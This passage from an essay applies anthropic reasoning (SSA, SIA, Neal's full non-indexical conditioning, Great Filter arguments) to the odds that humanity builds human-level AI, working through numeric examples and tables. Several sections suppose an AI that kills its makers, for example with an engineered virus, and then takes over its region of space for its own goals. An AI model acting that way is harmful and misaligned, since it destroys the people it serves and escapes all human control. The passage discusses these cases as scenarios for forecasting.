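*Universal Doomsday* (Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin, 2013) gives the general formula. If a fraction f of civilisations are long-lived, and each has R times as many observers as a short-lived one, the probability of finding yourself at the early stage is 1/(1 + f(R − 1)). In the example with AIs counted, R is 1,001, so the probability is 1/901 if f is 0.9 and 1/11 if f is 0.01.

They also try priors that allow for every value of f. If all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely, the chance that our own civilisation is long-lived falls from 50% to about 7% when R is a million, and to 14% when R is 1,001. Much of the fall to 2% in the example therefore comes from allowing only two values, 90% and 1%. Other priors give lower chances. If R is very large, a one-in-a-million probability that only a billionth of civilisations are long-lived is enough to keep our own chance below one in a thousand.

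None of this explains why civilisations fail. Olum argues in *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* that if only one civilisation in a billion grows large, we must have badly misunderstood how civilisations develop. A forecaster who accepts the 82 to 1 ratio also has to explain why most civilisations fail, though the failure rate is a less extreme 99%.

### Pereira's argument against superintelligence

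Pereira applies this reasoning to AIs that surpass the cleverest human by at least as much as that human surpasses a mouse. He assumes that if anyone creates one such AI, many will follow, and that they would then account for most of the conscious experience there will ever be. But if we should reason as though our experience were a random sample of all experience, most of it is probably not theirs, because ours is nothing like theirs. He concludes that we will probably never create such an AI.

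Pereira weights minds by their size because animals vastly outnumber people, and many of them are probably conscious. If every conscious being counted equally, a human would be a very untypical sample even without AI. But he argues that a human mind contains more consciousness than a mouse's, so a random portion of all consciousness may well be human. He compares this to the Earth's surface, where water is more typical than land although there are more countries than oceans.

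This seems to me the weakest part of the argument.

Pereira admits that nobody has measured whether humans have enough consciousness to outweigh the other animals. He adopts the weighting because it makes humans typical, but whether humans are typical is the question at issue. A simpler way to deal with mice is to exclude from the reference class beings that cannot reason about their place in the world. The class would still include AIs, since they could reason about theirs.

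In the running example, the weighting changes little. If each AI counted as a thousand humans, the odds for difficult engineering would rise from 82 to 1 to just under 90 to 1. The weighting matters more if a successful civilisation builds only a few enormous minds. In a simple head count, those minds would be negligible beside 10¹⁴ people, so the evidence would be neutral. Counting by size could bring the odds back towards 90 to 1.

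Pereira extends his conclusion about superintelligence to human-level AI with an analogy. Learning that a road is less than 100 miles long makes it less likely that the road is at least 10 miles long. In the same way, a lower chance of superintelligence means a lower chance of human-level AI, though he allows that the chance of human-level AI could still be over 50%. The link is weak, because a civilisation could build a modest number of human-level AIs and stop there, and those AIs would barely affect the count. He also suggests that superintelligent AI may be rare among intelligent species everywhere, which is the difficult-engineering hypothesis applied to more capable AI.

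### Whether AIs belong in the class

The answer depends partly on what counts as an observer. *Probabilistic inference in very large universes* (Azhar, Guth and Namjoo, 2026) counts any physical system that can record and use information, a definition that present-day computers meet. Pereira counts only conscious minds. *Antropocentric Bias* gives a reason to doubt that consciousness matters. If you hold a green ball that came from either a small group or a large one, it more likely came from the large one, even though balls observe nothing. This reasoning works for balls, but it doesn't show that you are a random sample from a class that includes unconscious things.

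If members must be conscious, the dispute becomes one of fact. The philosopher John Searle argued that a person could answer questions in Chinese by following written instructions without understanding a word, and that a computer running a program understands no more than that person. Pereira replies that single neurons understand nothing either, yet brains do. He adds that Searle accepts the brain as a kind of machine, so people might still build a conscious AI by other means. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports that the 67 experts surveyed gave a high probability that computers with subjective experience are possible in principle. But the argument requires the AIs that civilisations actually build in large numbers to be conscious. *The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) states the condition more fully: if civilisations commonly develop machine intelligences that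 outlast them, a randomly chosen observer might well be artificial.

A forum post, *The Anthropic Principle Tells Us That AGI Will Not Be Conscious*, reverses the argument. If the future were full of conscious AIs, you should expect to be one of them. You are not, so perhaps AIs will be built but will not be conscious. The post puts little weight on this argument, but it greatly weakens the 82-to-1 figure.

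Suppose you think AIs are equally likely to be conscious or not, however hard they are to build. The four combinations then each have a prior probability of 1/4. If AIs are not conscious, they are outside the reference class, and your evidence has a probability of 1 whether engineering is easy or difficult. If they are conscious, it has a probability of 1/901 if engineering is easy and 1/11 if it is difficult, as before. After rescaling, the probability that AIs would be conscious falls from 50% to about 4%, while the probability of easy engineering falls only from 50% to 48%. But if you began 90% sure that AIs would be conscious, the probability of easy engineering would fall to 36%, and if you began 99% sure, it would fall to 10%.

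The reversed argument also has problems. Lacki (2021), in *The Noonday Argument*, imagines applying SSA to fish, supposing that they outnumber people a hundred to one. Your being human would then be strong evidence that fish are not conscious. But fish being conscious would not reduce the number of conscious humans. A comment on the forum post makes a similar point with two universes, each with 10¹¹ humans, only one of which later has 10⁵⁰ conscious AIs. If all the humans use SSA, they will all be nearly certain they live in the universe without conscious AIs, and half of them will be wrong. Another commenter replies that only a tiny fraction of all observers are wrong, which is true if the AIs count as observers.

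An AI that reasoned this way would also have to choose a reference class. *Will an AGI/ASI adopt the doomsday argument?* points out that an early AI could choose only AIs, or AIs and humans together. If it chose only AIs, it would conclude that few more AIs are to come.

### Objections to SSA

An obvious objection is that nothing determines who belongs to the reference class. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, Radford Neal asks whether descendants with computers implanted in their brains would still belong to it. If they would not, and people colonise the galaxy only after getting the implants, the doomsday argument gives no reason to doubt that colonisation will happen. When we compare the two hypotheses about AI, how we classify such borderline cases could change the odds from favouring easy engineering to disfavouring it.

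One answer from defenders, given in *Apocalypse Now?* (2016), is that different reference classes don't give conflicting results. Its author, born at about 56° north, can rank himself by latitude among Scots, Europeans or everyone on Earth, and estimate the size of each group from his rank in it. That works when each group has its own unknown size. But each hypothesis about AI fixes the sizes of all the reference classes together, so the estimates bear on the same choice, and they support opposite hypotheses.

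Bostrom compares the reference class to a prior, over which reasonable people can differ, and trusts a conclusion more if it holds for many classes. The results about AI depend on which class is chosen. Worse, Lacki shows that solipsism meets Bostrom's standard. Suppose you allow a one-in-a-billion chance that you are the only conscious being ever to exist. If other people are real, you are one of about 10¹¹, so SSA multiplies the odds on solipsism by 10¹¹ and makes it about 99% likely. The result is much the same whether the class is humans, vertebrates or all observers.

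In *Anthropic decision theory* (2011), Armstrong links the reference class to the people the reasoner cares about. That may suit a theory of how to act, but it would be an odd basis for a forecast, because the forecast would then depend on whom the forecaster cares about.

Pereira prefers the widest class. In *An Argument for the Non-Arbitrary Existence Hypothesis using Anthropic Reasoning* (2020), he objects to limiting the class by date, because the same reasoning would let you put every thought in its own class and learn nothing. He cites Leslie's case, in which three people receive emeralds in one century and five thousand receive them in a later one. If you have an emerald and don't know which century it is, you should bet on the later one, even though the five thousand might not have been born yet. Pereira grants that our case differs, since we know which period we live in. Another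 difference, according to Lacki, is that both groups of emerald owners certainly exist at some time, whereas the existence of a large later population is what the doomsday argument is about.

In *Are We Typical?* (2007), Hartle and Srednicki reject the whole approach because we have no evidence that any random process selected us. They imagine a theory on which intelligent beings in Jupiter's atmosphere far outnumber humans, and say it would be absurd to reject it just because it makes humans untypical. Bousso's general answer to such doubts is that all science assumes typicality. When scientists reject a hypothesis because it makes their result extremely improbable, they assume that they are not very unusual observers.

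Azhar and colleagues also defend typicality, but they agree that the Jupiter inference is absurd. In their version of the story, the "jovians" are people on Earth with an undetectable gene. On one theory, a thousand times as many people have the gene as lack it, and on the other, nobody has it. You fall ill and take a drug that cures people with the gene and makes everyone else worse. You get worse. This is strong evidence against the first theory, because on that theory you would almost certainly have had the gene. The inference is sound because you didn't know which group you belonged to before taking the drug. We, however, have always known that we are humans and not AIs. On this view, AIs that know what they are do not belong in our reference class, so our being human favors neither hypothesis.

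### Coins that nobody has tossed

SSA can also give strange predictions. Suppose humans are the only civilisation, and they agree to toss a fair coin and create 10¹⁴ artificial minds if it lands heads, or ban AI permanently if it lands tails. If the reference class includes AIs, your being human makes tails about a thousand times as likely as heads, even though nobody has tossed the coin yet. Bostrom's paper on Adam and Eve has an even odder case. The couple know that a child would lead to billions of descendants, and they firmly resolve to have one unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. Under SSA, they can expect the deer to appear.

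Bostrom stresses that SSA's probabilities are degrees of belief, so they do not imply that future people exert a force on coins or deer. Near-certainty about a fair coin is still hard to accept, though. The presence of other civilisations does more to reduce the difficulty. If ten others among the thousand build AI whatever we do, our coin changes the size of the reference class by only about 9%, and the probability of tails is 52%.

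Another way to avoid the odd predictions is to narrow the reference class to observers who share your present evidence, which here means people who know that the coin is still in the air. This also blocks the doomsday argument, but it rules out a good deal of ordinary learning too. Suppose God makes a thousand people whichever way a coin lands, and gives all of them red jackets on heads but only one of them a red jacket on tails. Seeing that your jacket is red ought to be strong evidence for heads. But if the class contains only people who have seen that their jackets are red, all of its members see red either way, so you learn nothing about the coin.

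Azhar and colleagues avoid this by fixing the class before the observation, while it still includes the people who will turn out to be wearing blue. They leave the doomsday argument as an open question. They also give each possible universe more weight the more observers it has in your state of mind, which brings their method much closer to SIA. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that anyone who rejects SIA must accept the doomsday argument and even stranger conclusions.

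## Comparing them by the number of observers in our position

Unlike SSA, SIA leaves the odds even in the thousand-civilisation example. It gives both hypotheses the same weight because 10¹⁴ people are in your position whichever is true. The chance that humans build human-level AI therefore stays at 45.5%.

We can reach the same result in two stages, though stopping after the first gives a very different answer. In the first, you wake in the dark with amnesia. You know that you are a mind somewhere in the universe, but not whether you evolved or were built. The easy universe has 901 × 10¹⁴ minds and the difficult one has 11 × 10¹⁴, so SIA favours easy engineering by 901 to 11, or about 82 to 1. In the second, your memory returns, and you find that you are an evolved person in a civilisation without human-level AI. This discovery favours difficult engineering by the same 82 to 1, cancelling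 the first update.

| | Easy engineering | Difficult engineering | Odds, easy to difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Multiply by the number of minds (in units of 10¹⁴) | 901 | 11 | 82 to 1 |
| Multiply by the share who are evolved people before AI | 1/901 | 1/11 | 1 to 82 |
| Result | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |

The third row is the SSA calculation with AIs in the reference class. SIA adds the second row, which exactly cancels the third however many AIs each civilisation builds. The evolved people who live after our stage cancel out in the same way, because they know that they live later.

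AIs who know that they are AIs therefore give an SIA user no reason to favour either hypothesis. Radford Neal's *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* gives a more extreme example. The Earth has about 10²¹ times as many bacteria as humans. Counting intelligent observers would multiply the odds that bacteria are intelligent by 10²¹, but knowing that you are not a bacterium divides the odds by the same factor. An SSA user with a broad reference class makes only the division, and so becomes absurdly sure that bacteria are not intelligent.

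SIA also gives a sensible answer about the untossed coin that decides whether a solitary humanity creates artificial minds. The same 10¹¹ people are in your position however the coin lands, so the probability of heads is 1/2. Adelstein makes the general point in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*. SIA can justify confidence that a past event happened, on the grounds that the event would have led to more people like you, but it gives no such reason to expect a future event.

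SIA can favour one hypothesis over the other only if they imply different numbers of observers in our position. The numbers could differ if AI spread through space and stopped later civilisations from reaching our stage, or if there were conscious simulated people who could not tell their experiences from ours. The example excludes both possibilities.

### How SIA can still favour early AI

Shulman's talk on evolution and AI has a slide headed "SIA favors early AI". This is compatible with the 1 to 1 result because he is comparing theories that differ in how many civilisations evolve. SIA favours theories on which experiences like yours are common, so it favours theories on which intelligence evolves easily. If AI also tends to be easy to design on those theories, SIA favours early AI.

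SIA favours easy evolution by an enormous factor. Shulman and Bostrom compare a hypothesis on which most planets with life produce human-level intelligence with one on which only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. The first implies about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with people like us, so SIA multiplies the odds in its favour by that number. Even if biological evidence favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one, an SIA user would still favour easy evolution by 10⁹⁷⁶ to 1.

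Easier evolution can mean fewer observers in our position. As Carter saw, if intelligence evolved very fast, few civilisations would arise on planets as old as ours. Shulman and Bostrom therefore think SIA might favour an intermediate difficulty, at which intelligence evolves fairly reliably but slowly. The absence of visible alien civilisations may also limit how easy evolution could be, because, as *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) points out, SIA alone favours a crowded universe.

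The link from evolution to engineering is much weaker. Suppose you think intelligence is equally likely to be easy or hard to evolve. Suppose also that 1,000 civilisations reach our stage if it is easy and 10 do if it is hard, and that the probability of easy engineering is 80% if evolution is easy and 20% if evolution is hard. These probabilities are the tighter of the two links used for the starting odds.

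| Intelligence is | Prior | Civilisations at our stage | Prior × civilisations | Probability under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to evolve, easy to engineer | 40% | 1,000 | 400 | 79.2% |
| Easy to evolve, difficult to engineer | 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 19.8% |
| Hard to evolve, easy to engineer | 10% | 10 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Hard to evolve, difficult to engineer | 40% | 10 | 4 | 0.8% |

The probability of easy engineering rises from 50% to about 79%, and the chance that humans build human-level AI rises from 45.5% to about 72%. So Shulman's preference returns once the number of civilisations can vary. But SIA leaves the odds between the first two rows at 4 to 1. It only removes most of the weight from the two rows with hard evolution, so the probability of easy engineering cannot exceed 80%. Even if easy evolution produced 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many civilisations, the odds on easy engineering would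 rise only fourfold. With the looser link, 60% and 40%, they would rise by half, and with no link they would not change.

Neal gives a reason to think the link may be weaker than it looks. A universe could have many people like you because it has many Earth-like planets, because life starts readily on them, or because life often leads to intelligence. If our failure to detect aliens limits how common intelligent life can be, these factors need not all be favourable, and SIA gives less support to any particular one. Only the last bears much on how hard AI is to engineer. Shulman and Bostrom likewise allow that, under SIA, intelligence could be some orders of magnitude harder to evolve than once per solar system. Intelligence could then be quite hard to evolve, but the odds could not be as low as 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

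### Full non-indexical conditioning

Neal regards both SSA and SIA as ad hoc. He instead proposes *full non-indexical conditioning*, which gives nearly the same results as SIA. Under this method, you update on everything you know, including your most trivial memories, but you treat the evidence as the fact that *someone* has those memories, leaving out the indexical information that this someone is you.

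His example is an experiment with between 1 and 20 subjects, each number equally likely. The subjects sit in separate rooms and each toss a coin three times. You take part and get heads, tails, tails. If your evidence were only that some subject got this sequence, you would think 20 subjects about 7.4 times as likely as one. That seems wrong, because everyone had to get some sequence, and the one you got should not affect your estimate of the number of subjects.

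But you also know that the subject who got heads, tails, tails has your hair colour, your taste in music and many other traits of yours. Any particular subject is extremely unlikely to match all of these, so the chance that somebody does is almost exactly proportional to the number of subjects. Twenty subjects are therefore 20 times as likely as one, which is also the SIA answer.

If each of N observers has a tiny chance ε of having your exact memories, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is approximately Nε when Nε is small. The likelihood ratio between two hypotheses is then the ratio of the numbers of observers who might have had your memories, just as under SIA. For the two hypotheses about AI, that number is 10¹⁴ under both. An AI that knows it is artificial could not have the memories of an evolved person, so it isn't counted, and there is no factor of 82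 to cancel.

The two methods give different results in a universe so large that somebody with your memories almost certainly exists. Beyond that size, additional observers make no difference to Neal's calculation, while SIA still gives more probability to hypotheses with more observers.

Neal also argues that SIA gives the right answer when theories differ in how densely civilisations are scattered. He compares an astronomical theory that Earth-like planets form only in a narrow band of the galaxy, say 1% of it, with a rival theory that they form everywhere. He then imagines that every star is home to a dozen intelligent beings made of plasma. The ones in our Sun don't know where in the galaxy they are, and they discover people on Earth. This discovery was a hundred times as likely if Earth-like planets form everywhere, so they should favour that theory by 100 to 1.

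Humans who use SIA get the same odds from their own existence, but those who use SSA with only planet-dwellers in the reference class stay at even odds. The SSA users therefore disagree with the star-beings even after the two groups have shared all their evidence. They can restore agreement by adding the star-beings to the class, but their conclusions about planets then depend on the number of star-beings, which ought to be irrelevant.

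I think this is the best argument for counting our existence as evidence that intelligence evolves easily. It also supports the 1 to 1 result. If the star-beings found a civilisation at our stage, they would learn nothing about whether such civilisations usually go on to build AI, because they were equally likely to find one under either hypothesis.

### The presumptuous philosopher

The standard objection to SIA is a thought experiment called the presumptuous philosopher. Bostrom and Ćirković regard it as close to a refutation in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*. In it, physicists have narrowed their search to two theories that fit the evidence equally well. One implies a trillion trillion observers and the other a trillion trillion trillion. A cheap experiment would show which theory is right, but a philosopher who uses SIA says the experiment is unnecessary because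 the second theory is already a trillion times as likely.

In a second version, the theories agree about the size of the universe but differ by a factor of a trillion in the density of observers. The physicists run the experiment, and the result favours the sparse theory. The experiment had a one-in-a-million chance of giving a misleading result, so the philosopher still gives the sparse theory only a one-in-a-million chance of being true, and bets on the crowded theory again.

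The second version closely resembles a choice between easy and hard evolution, so it is a serious objection to Shulman's argument for early AI. It does not apply to the matched comparison, where the number of observers in our position is the same under both hypotheses and the philosopher has no reason to prefer either.

Neal describes a case that troubles him. You calculate the number of Earth-like planets in the galaxy using Newton's theory of gravity and get a thousand, then try again with Einstein's theory and get a billion. After allowing for the chance of a mistake, you think the two figures are equally likely. Under SIA, you should then be a million times more confident in the billion than in the thousand, before you have checked the calculation.

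Adelstein replies with a thought experiment in which there are a googolplex of eggs, and either they all hatch into people or only a few million do. You have hatched, so Adelstein thinks you should find it far more likely that they all did. That would be ordinary reasoning if you had spent a few seconds in the egg wondering whether it would hatch, and Adelstein argues that leaving out those few seconds should make no difference. An SSA user will reject this step, because with those seconds you already existed and could have failed to hatch, but without them it is unclear that there was anyone who could have failed to hatch.

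A stronger reply is that SSA users are presumptuous too. In another of Adelstein's cases, archaeologists find good evidence that quadrillions of prehistoric people, all very similar to modern humans, lived before us. An SSA user objects that the evidence must be wrong, because it would make us surprisingly late among humans. *The unpresumptuous philosopher* adds that an SSA user who knows they are within some finite region becomes certain that the world is finite. SIA's extreme confidence is therefore a poor reason to adopt SSA instead.

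Adelstein also takes up Carlsmith's point that nobody should be certain of SIA. Suppose the philosopher is 90% confident in SIA and gives the other 10% to a rule that leaves the two theories at even odds. Their overall confidence in the crowded theory is then about 95%, so the experiment is well worth running. If it favours the sparse theory, that result had a probability of about one in a million under SIA and one half under the other rule, so the philosopher's confidence in SIA should fall to about 1 in 55,000. It would be a mistake to keep betting after that, and SIA does not require it.

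The physicist Ken Olum tried a different defence. He accepts the philosopher's reasoning but suggests that a theory deserves a lower prior the larger the universe it describes, much as you would trust a stranger's promise less the more money it offered. Bostrom and Ćirković, who call SIA "a blind alley", answer that cosmologists show no such preference for small universes, and that this preference would not help with the second version, where both universes are the same size. Lowering the prior in proportion to the number of observers would help, but it would cancel SIA and bring back the doomsday argument.

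Ćirković objects in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?* that SIA is ad hoc and that there is no compelling reason to accept it. Neal's later star-beings argument partly answers this objection, because it supports SIA's result without assuming SIA. But it helps only when comparing theories that differ in the density of observers. Neal finds no comparable argument for theories that differ in the size of the universe, and he leaves that question open.

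### Infinite worlds

If you give any probability above zero to a universe with infinitely many people like you, SIA raises that probability to 1. No astronomical observation could then lower it. Adelstein accepts this, and also argues that SIA gives strong reason to think that every possible person exists. He points out that some philosophers already hold views that would imply this, such as David Lewis's view that every possible world is real. Readers who find those views incredible will count the implication heavily against SIA.

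An infinite universe would also undermine SIA's preference for easy evolution. It would contain infinitely many people in our position even if intelligence evolved on only 1 planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, so neither hypothesis would imply more of them than the other. Adelstein uses the same reasoning to deny that SIA predicts an early end for humanity. Applied to evolution, this reasoning removes the factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and Shulman's argument for early AI fails without that factor.

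If an SIA user instead compares how many people there are in a typical region of a given size, easy evolution regains its advantage. But this comparison needs a *measure*, a rule for weighing parts of an infinite population against each other, and *Against Self-Location* (2024) holds that no choice of measure seems rationally compelling. It also questions whether we are rationally required to divide our confidence in any particular way among observers in a finite world.

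Neal's method doesn't solve the problem. In a large enough universe, somebody has your memories whether evolution is easy or hard, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The ratio is also 1 for nearly any two theories, because for every possible laboratory result, somebody somewhere remembers seeing it. Neal therefore develops most of his argument for universes too small to contain exact duplicates.

Infinite populations are less of a problem for the matched comparison. Both hypotheses imply the same number of people at our stage in a typical region, so counting by region leaves the odds at 1 to 1. Anyone who refuses to compare infinite populations also has no reason to change those odds. An SIA user therefore has better reason to stay neutral between the matched hypotheses than to expect AI to be easy because intelligence evolved.

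## Allowing for AI that spreads through space, and for the empty sky

SIA favoured neither of the matched hypotheses in the thousand-civilisation example because its AIs did not spread through space. If AIs do spread and take over the planets they reach, no later civilisation can arise there. Because of this *pre-emption*, fewer civilisations reach our stage if engineering is easy, even when the two hypotheses imply that the same number would reach it without interference.

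So far, nobody seems to have taken over our part of space. Hanson calls whatever makes it very improbable that a given star gives rise to a visibly spreading civilisation the *Great Filter*. *The Great Filter – Is it just a matter of time?* distinguishes an early filter, which stops most planets before they reach our stage, from a late one, which stops civilisations like ours from going further.

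The empty sky limits the number of civilisations that reach our stage multiplied by the fraction of them that go on to spread. The Milky Way has about 10¹¹ stars, and apparently none of them has produced a civilisation that spread. If one star in a billion produces a civilisation at our stage, the galaxy has a hundred of them, and probably no more than about one in a hundred can go on to spread. If nearly all civilisations go on to spread, the galaxy can have only about one at our stage. The sky looks the same in both cases, but the first has a hundred times as many civilisations in our position.

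### Grace's argument against an AI explosion

SIA therefore favours a late filter. Katja Grace's *SIA doomsday: The filter is ahead* (2010) shows this with three small hypothetical worlds, each with three planets that can pass through three stages of life. We are at stage 2, and in every world one planet reaches stage 3. The worlds differ only in where the filter stops the other two planets.

| Where the filter is | Planets reaching stage 1 | Planets reaching stage 2 | Planets reaching stage 3 |
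|---|---|---|---|
| Before stage 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Between stages 1 and 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Between stages 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The worlds start out equally likely, but SIA weights each by the number of planets at our stage, so the odds become 1 to 1 to 3. This gives a 60% probability that the filter is still ahead of us, and with a realistic number of planets the probability would be close to 100%. Hanson reported the result in his blog post *Very Bad News*.

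Grace then applied this reasoning to an AI explosion, in which AI rapidly becomes far more capable and rebuilds all the space it can reach to suit its own goals. The argument has five steps:

1. If an earlier civilisation within range had set off such an explosion, its AI would already have rebuilt our part of space.
2. No AI appears to have done so.
3. If civilisations like ours usually set off explosions, we must therefore be about the first within range. The whole filter is behind us, and hardly anyone else is in our position.
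4. If civilisations like ours almost never do, part of the filter is ahead, and many others can be in our position.
5. SIA favours the hypothesis with more observers in our position, so it favours the view that explosions almost never happen. The factor is the amount of extra early filtering that the rival view needs.

The empty sky is some evidence against an explosion even without SIA, and much stronger evidence with it. If we don't know how much of the filter is in our past and how much is in our future, learning that the whole filter is enormous should make us expect both parts to be larger than we had thought.

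Whether the AI is hostile makes no difference to the argument. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* ("UFAI" stands for "unfriendly AI") points out that an AI that killed its makers and then expanded would leave the sky no emptier than its makers would have. The post also argues that if you are confident that humans will probably create an expanding AI, you should conclude that there are few civilisations like ours, since we see no such AIs. This conclusion is easy to accept under SSA but not under SIA, which gives overwhelming reason to think that there are many such civilisations.

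*sia wont doom you* objects that Grace's argument leaves out time. We know roughly how old the galaxy is, and an empty sky means less in a young galaxy, where nobody has had time to spread. The three-world example is open to this objection because it has no dates, but later models include them and still find the same shift. (A separate reply, in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, is that most people in our position may be simulated.)

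### Up to a thousand civilisations in one region

To include pre-emption in the running example, suppose that the 1,000 civilisations would arise one after another in the same region of space, and that the first to build human-level AI takes the whole region at once. Let p be the chance that each civilisation builds it, which is 0.9 if engineering is easy and 0.01 if it is difficult.

The first civilisation always reaches our stage. The second reaches it only if the first failed, which has a probability of 1 − p, and the third only if both of its predecessors failed, which has a probability of (1 − p)². The expected number that reach our stage is the sum of a thousand such terms:

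1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)⁹⁹⁹ = (1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰)/p

The region has about 1.1 civilisations if engineering is easy and 100 if it is difficult. SIA therefore favours difficult engineering by about 90 to 1, and the chance that humans build human-level AI falls from 45.5% to about 2%. We can check the 2% by counting. Almost exactly one civilisation in the region builds AI on either hypothesis, so the two hypotheses together have two builders among about 101 civilisations.

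The result depends on how crowded the region would be if nobody took it over.

| Civilisations that would arise | Reach our stage if engineering is easy | Reach our stage if it is difficult | SIA's odds for difficult engineering | Chance that humans build human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 | 45.5% |
| 10 | 1.1 | 9.6 | 8.6 to 1 | 10% |
| 100 | 1.1 | 63 | 57 to 1 | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 100 | 90 to 1 | 2% |

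If a region has only one civilisation, there is no other for it to pre-empt, so the odds stay even. But an SIA user who is unsure how crowded the region is will still strongly favour difficult engineering. If the region would, with equal probability, produce one civilisation or a thousand, the odds for difficult engineering are about 48 to 1, because SIA puts most of the weight on a crowded region where AI is difficult.

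If the reference class is people at our stage, SSA instead leaves the odds even, because all of them find their region unclaimed whichever hypothesis is true. If the class includes AIs, SSA still favours difficult engineering by about 82 to 1, so pre-emption brings SIA roughly into agreement with that version of SSA.

We do not know whether any civilisation came before us in our region. Suppose the universe has many such regions. If engineering is easy, 90% of the civilisations at our stage are the first in their region, but if it is difficult, only 1% are. Learning that we are the first would therefore multiply the odds of easy engineering by 90. Those odds would go from 90 to 1 against to even under SIA, and from even to 90 to 1 in favour under SSA with people at our stage as the reference class. As in God's Coin Toss, the discovery changes the odds by the same factor under both rules,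 but the starting odds differ. Each failed predecessor whose ruins we found would divide the odds of easy engineering by 9.9, since 99% of civilisations fail if engineering is difficult and only 10% if it is easy.

An AI would need time to take over a galaxy. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, estimates that probes travelling at 1% of the speed of light would cross the Milky Way's disc in about 10 million years. If a thousand civilisations arose there over five billion years, they would arise five million years apart on average, so about two more could reach our stage while the AI was still spreading. That would lower SIA's odds from 90:1 to about 33:1. At 10% of the speed of light, the odds would be about 76:1.

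### What the AI does next

The shift towards difficult engineering depends on what AI does once a civilisation has built it.

| What the AI does | Does it stop later civilisations? | SIA's odds | Could it help to explain the empty sky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes over its region | Yes | 90 to 1 for difficult engineering | No |
| Destroys its makers and goes no further | No | 1 to 1 | Yes, if there are almost no exceptions |
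| Stays quiet and leaves other planets alone | No | 1 to 1 | Yes |

AI that takes over its region of space cannot explain the empty sky. The puzzle is why nobody has spread through space, and any such AI would have done so.

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, the astronomer Michael Garrett (2024) argues that civilisations develop superintelligent AI before they can settle other planets, and that it ends them after only 100 to 200 years of using radio. He optimistically assumes that one new radio-using civilisation appears in the galaxy every hundred years, so with lifetimes that short, only one or two would exist at any time. On this account, engineering is easy, but AI doesn't stop other civilisations from arising, so SIA gives no reason to favour difficult engineering.

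Short lifetimes would explain why we hear no radio signals, but not why no AI has spread. Garrett notes that machines would be especially well suited to space travel. His account therefore works only if the AI perishes too, as it might in a nuclear war started by automated weapons. But he also suggests a superintelligence might kill its makers with an engineered virus, which would leave the AI alive and free to expand. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* counts such an AI as an expanding civilisation in its own right.

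If many civilisations build AI, a region is likely to stay empty only if each AI is very unlikely to spread. If 900 civilisations build AI and each AI has a 1% chance of spreading, the chance that none of them spreads is about 0.01%. For even a 50% chance of an empty region, each AI's chance of spreading would have to be about 1 in 1,300.

Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, proposes that contraception leads intelligent species to dwindle away. On this account, their machines never become conscious, so they remain tools and stop working when nobody is left to use them. But a shrinking civilisation could launch a self-copying probe before it died out. The probe would need only instructions and materials to copy itself, so whether it was conscious seems irrelevant.

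Alternatively, AI may be common and take no notice of us. In most of the simulations in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020), artificial intelligence comes to dominate the Milky Way. The paper suggests that an AI would probably see unrelated biological life as neither a threat nor a resource, and would ignore or study it. SIA would then still favour neither hypothesis, however far the AI travelled, because the AI would not have stopped anyone from reaching our stage. If it spread invisibly but prevented later civilisations, the odds would still be 90 to 1.

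At least some AIs would probably not leave other planets alone. Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, argues that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and that a civilisation stays at home only if all its members agree to, because any one of them could start an expansion with a single self-copying spacecraft.

The astronomer Sergey Popov argued in 2026 that civilisations guided by rational AI might see no point in large-scale expansion if the motives for it are mostly prestige and romance. Ivliev replies that spreading would also preserve knowledge and insure against disaster, with few resources. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which a square kilometre of solar collectors near Earth's orbit would receive in a few hours. By launching one probe a year, a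 civilisation could send one to each of roughly 10,000 nearby star systems in about 10,000 years.

Ivliev infers that probably no old, stable civilisation within range of us ever built an AI-run industry in space. This is compatible with easy engineering, because a civilisation could build human-level AI without ever building such an industry. The inference is also weaker than it looks, because Ivliev expects the probes to be small and faint, and nobody has searched the Solar System well enough to rule them out.

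The 90 to 1 figure needs adjusting if a forecaster is unsure whether AI would take over its region. Suppose AI is equally likely to always take over or never do so, regardless of how hard it is to build. If AI never takes over, all 1,000 civilisations reach our stage on either hypothesis. Adding the two possibilities gives difficult engineering a weight of 1,100 and easy engineering a weight of about 1,001, so the odds under SIA favour difficult engineering by only 1.1 to 1. The chance that humans build human-level AI is then 43%, down slightly from 45.5%, while the probability that AI takes over falls from 50% to about 5%.

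If you began 90% sure that human-level AI takes over its region, the chance that humans build it would be 32%, and if you began 99% sure, it would be 9%. SIA is therefore mainly a reason to doubt that AI takes over. It is a strong reason to doubt that humans will build human-level AI only if you were already almost certain that it would take over.

### Models of expanding civilisations

Several researchers have replaced the single region with a whole universe in which civilisations arise at random places and times and expand at a fraction of the speed of light. Their models cover expansion in general. A civilisation might expand without human-level AI, or build AI that doesn't spread through space, so the proportion that expand is not quite the p of the example.

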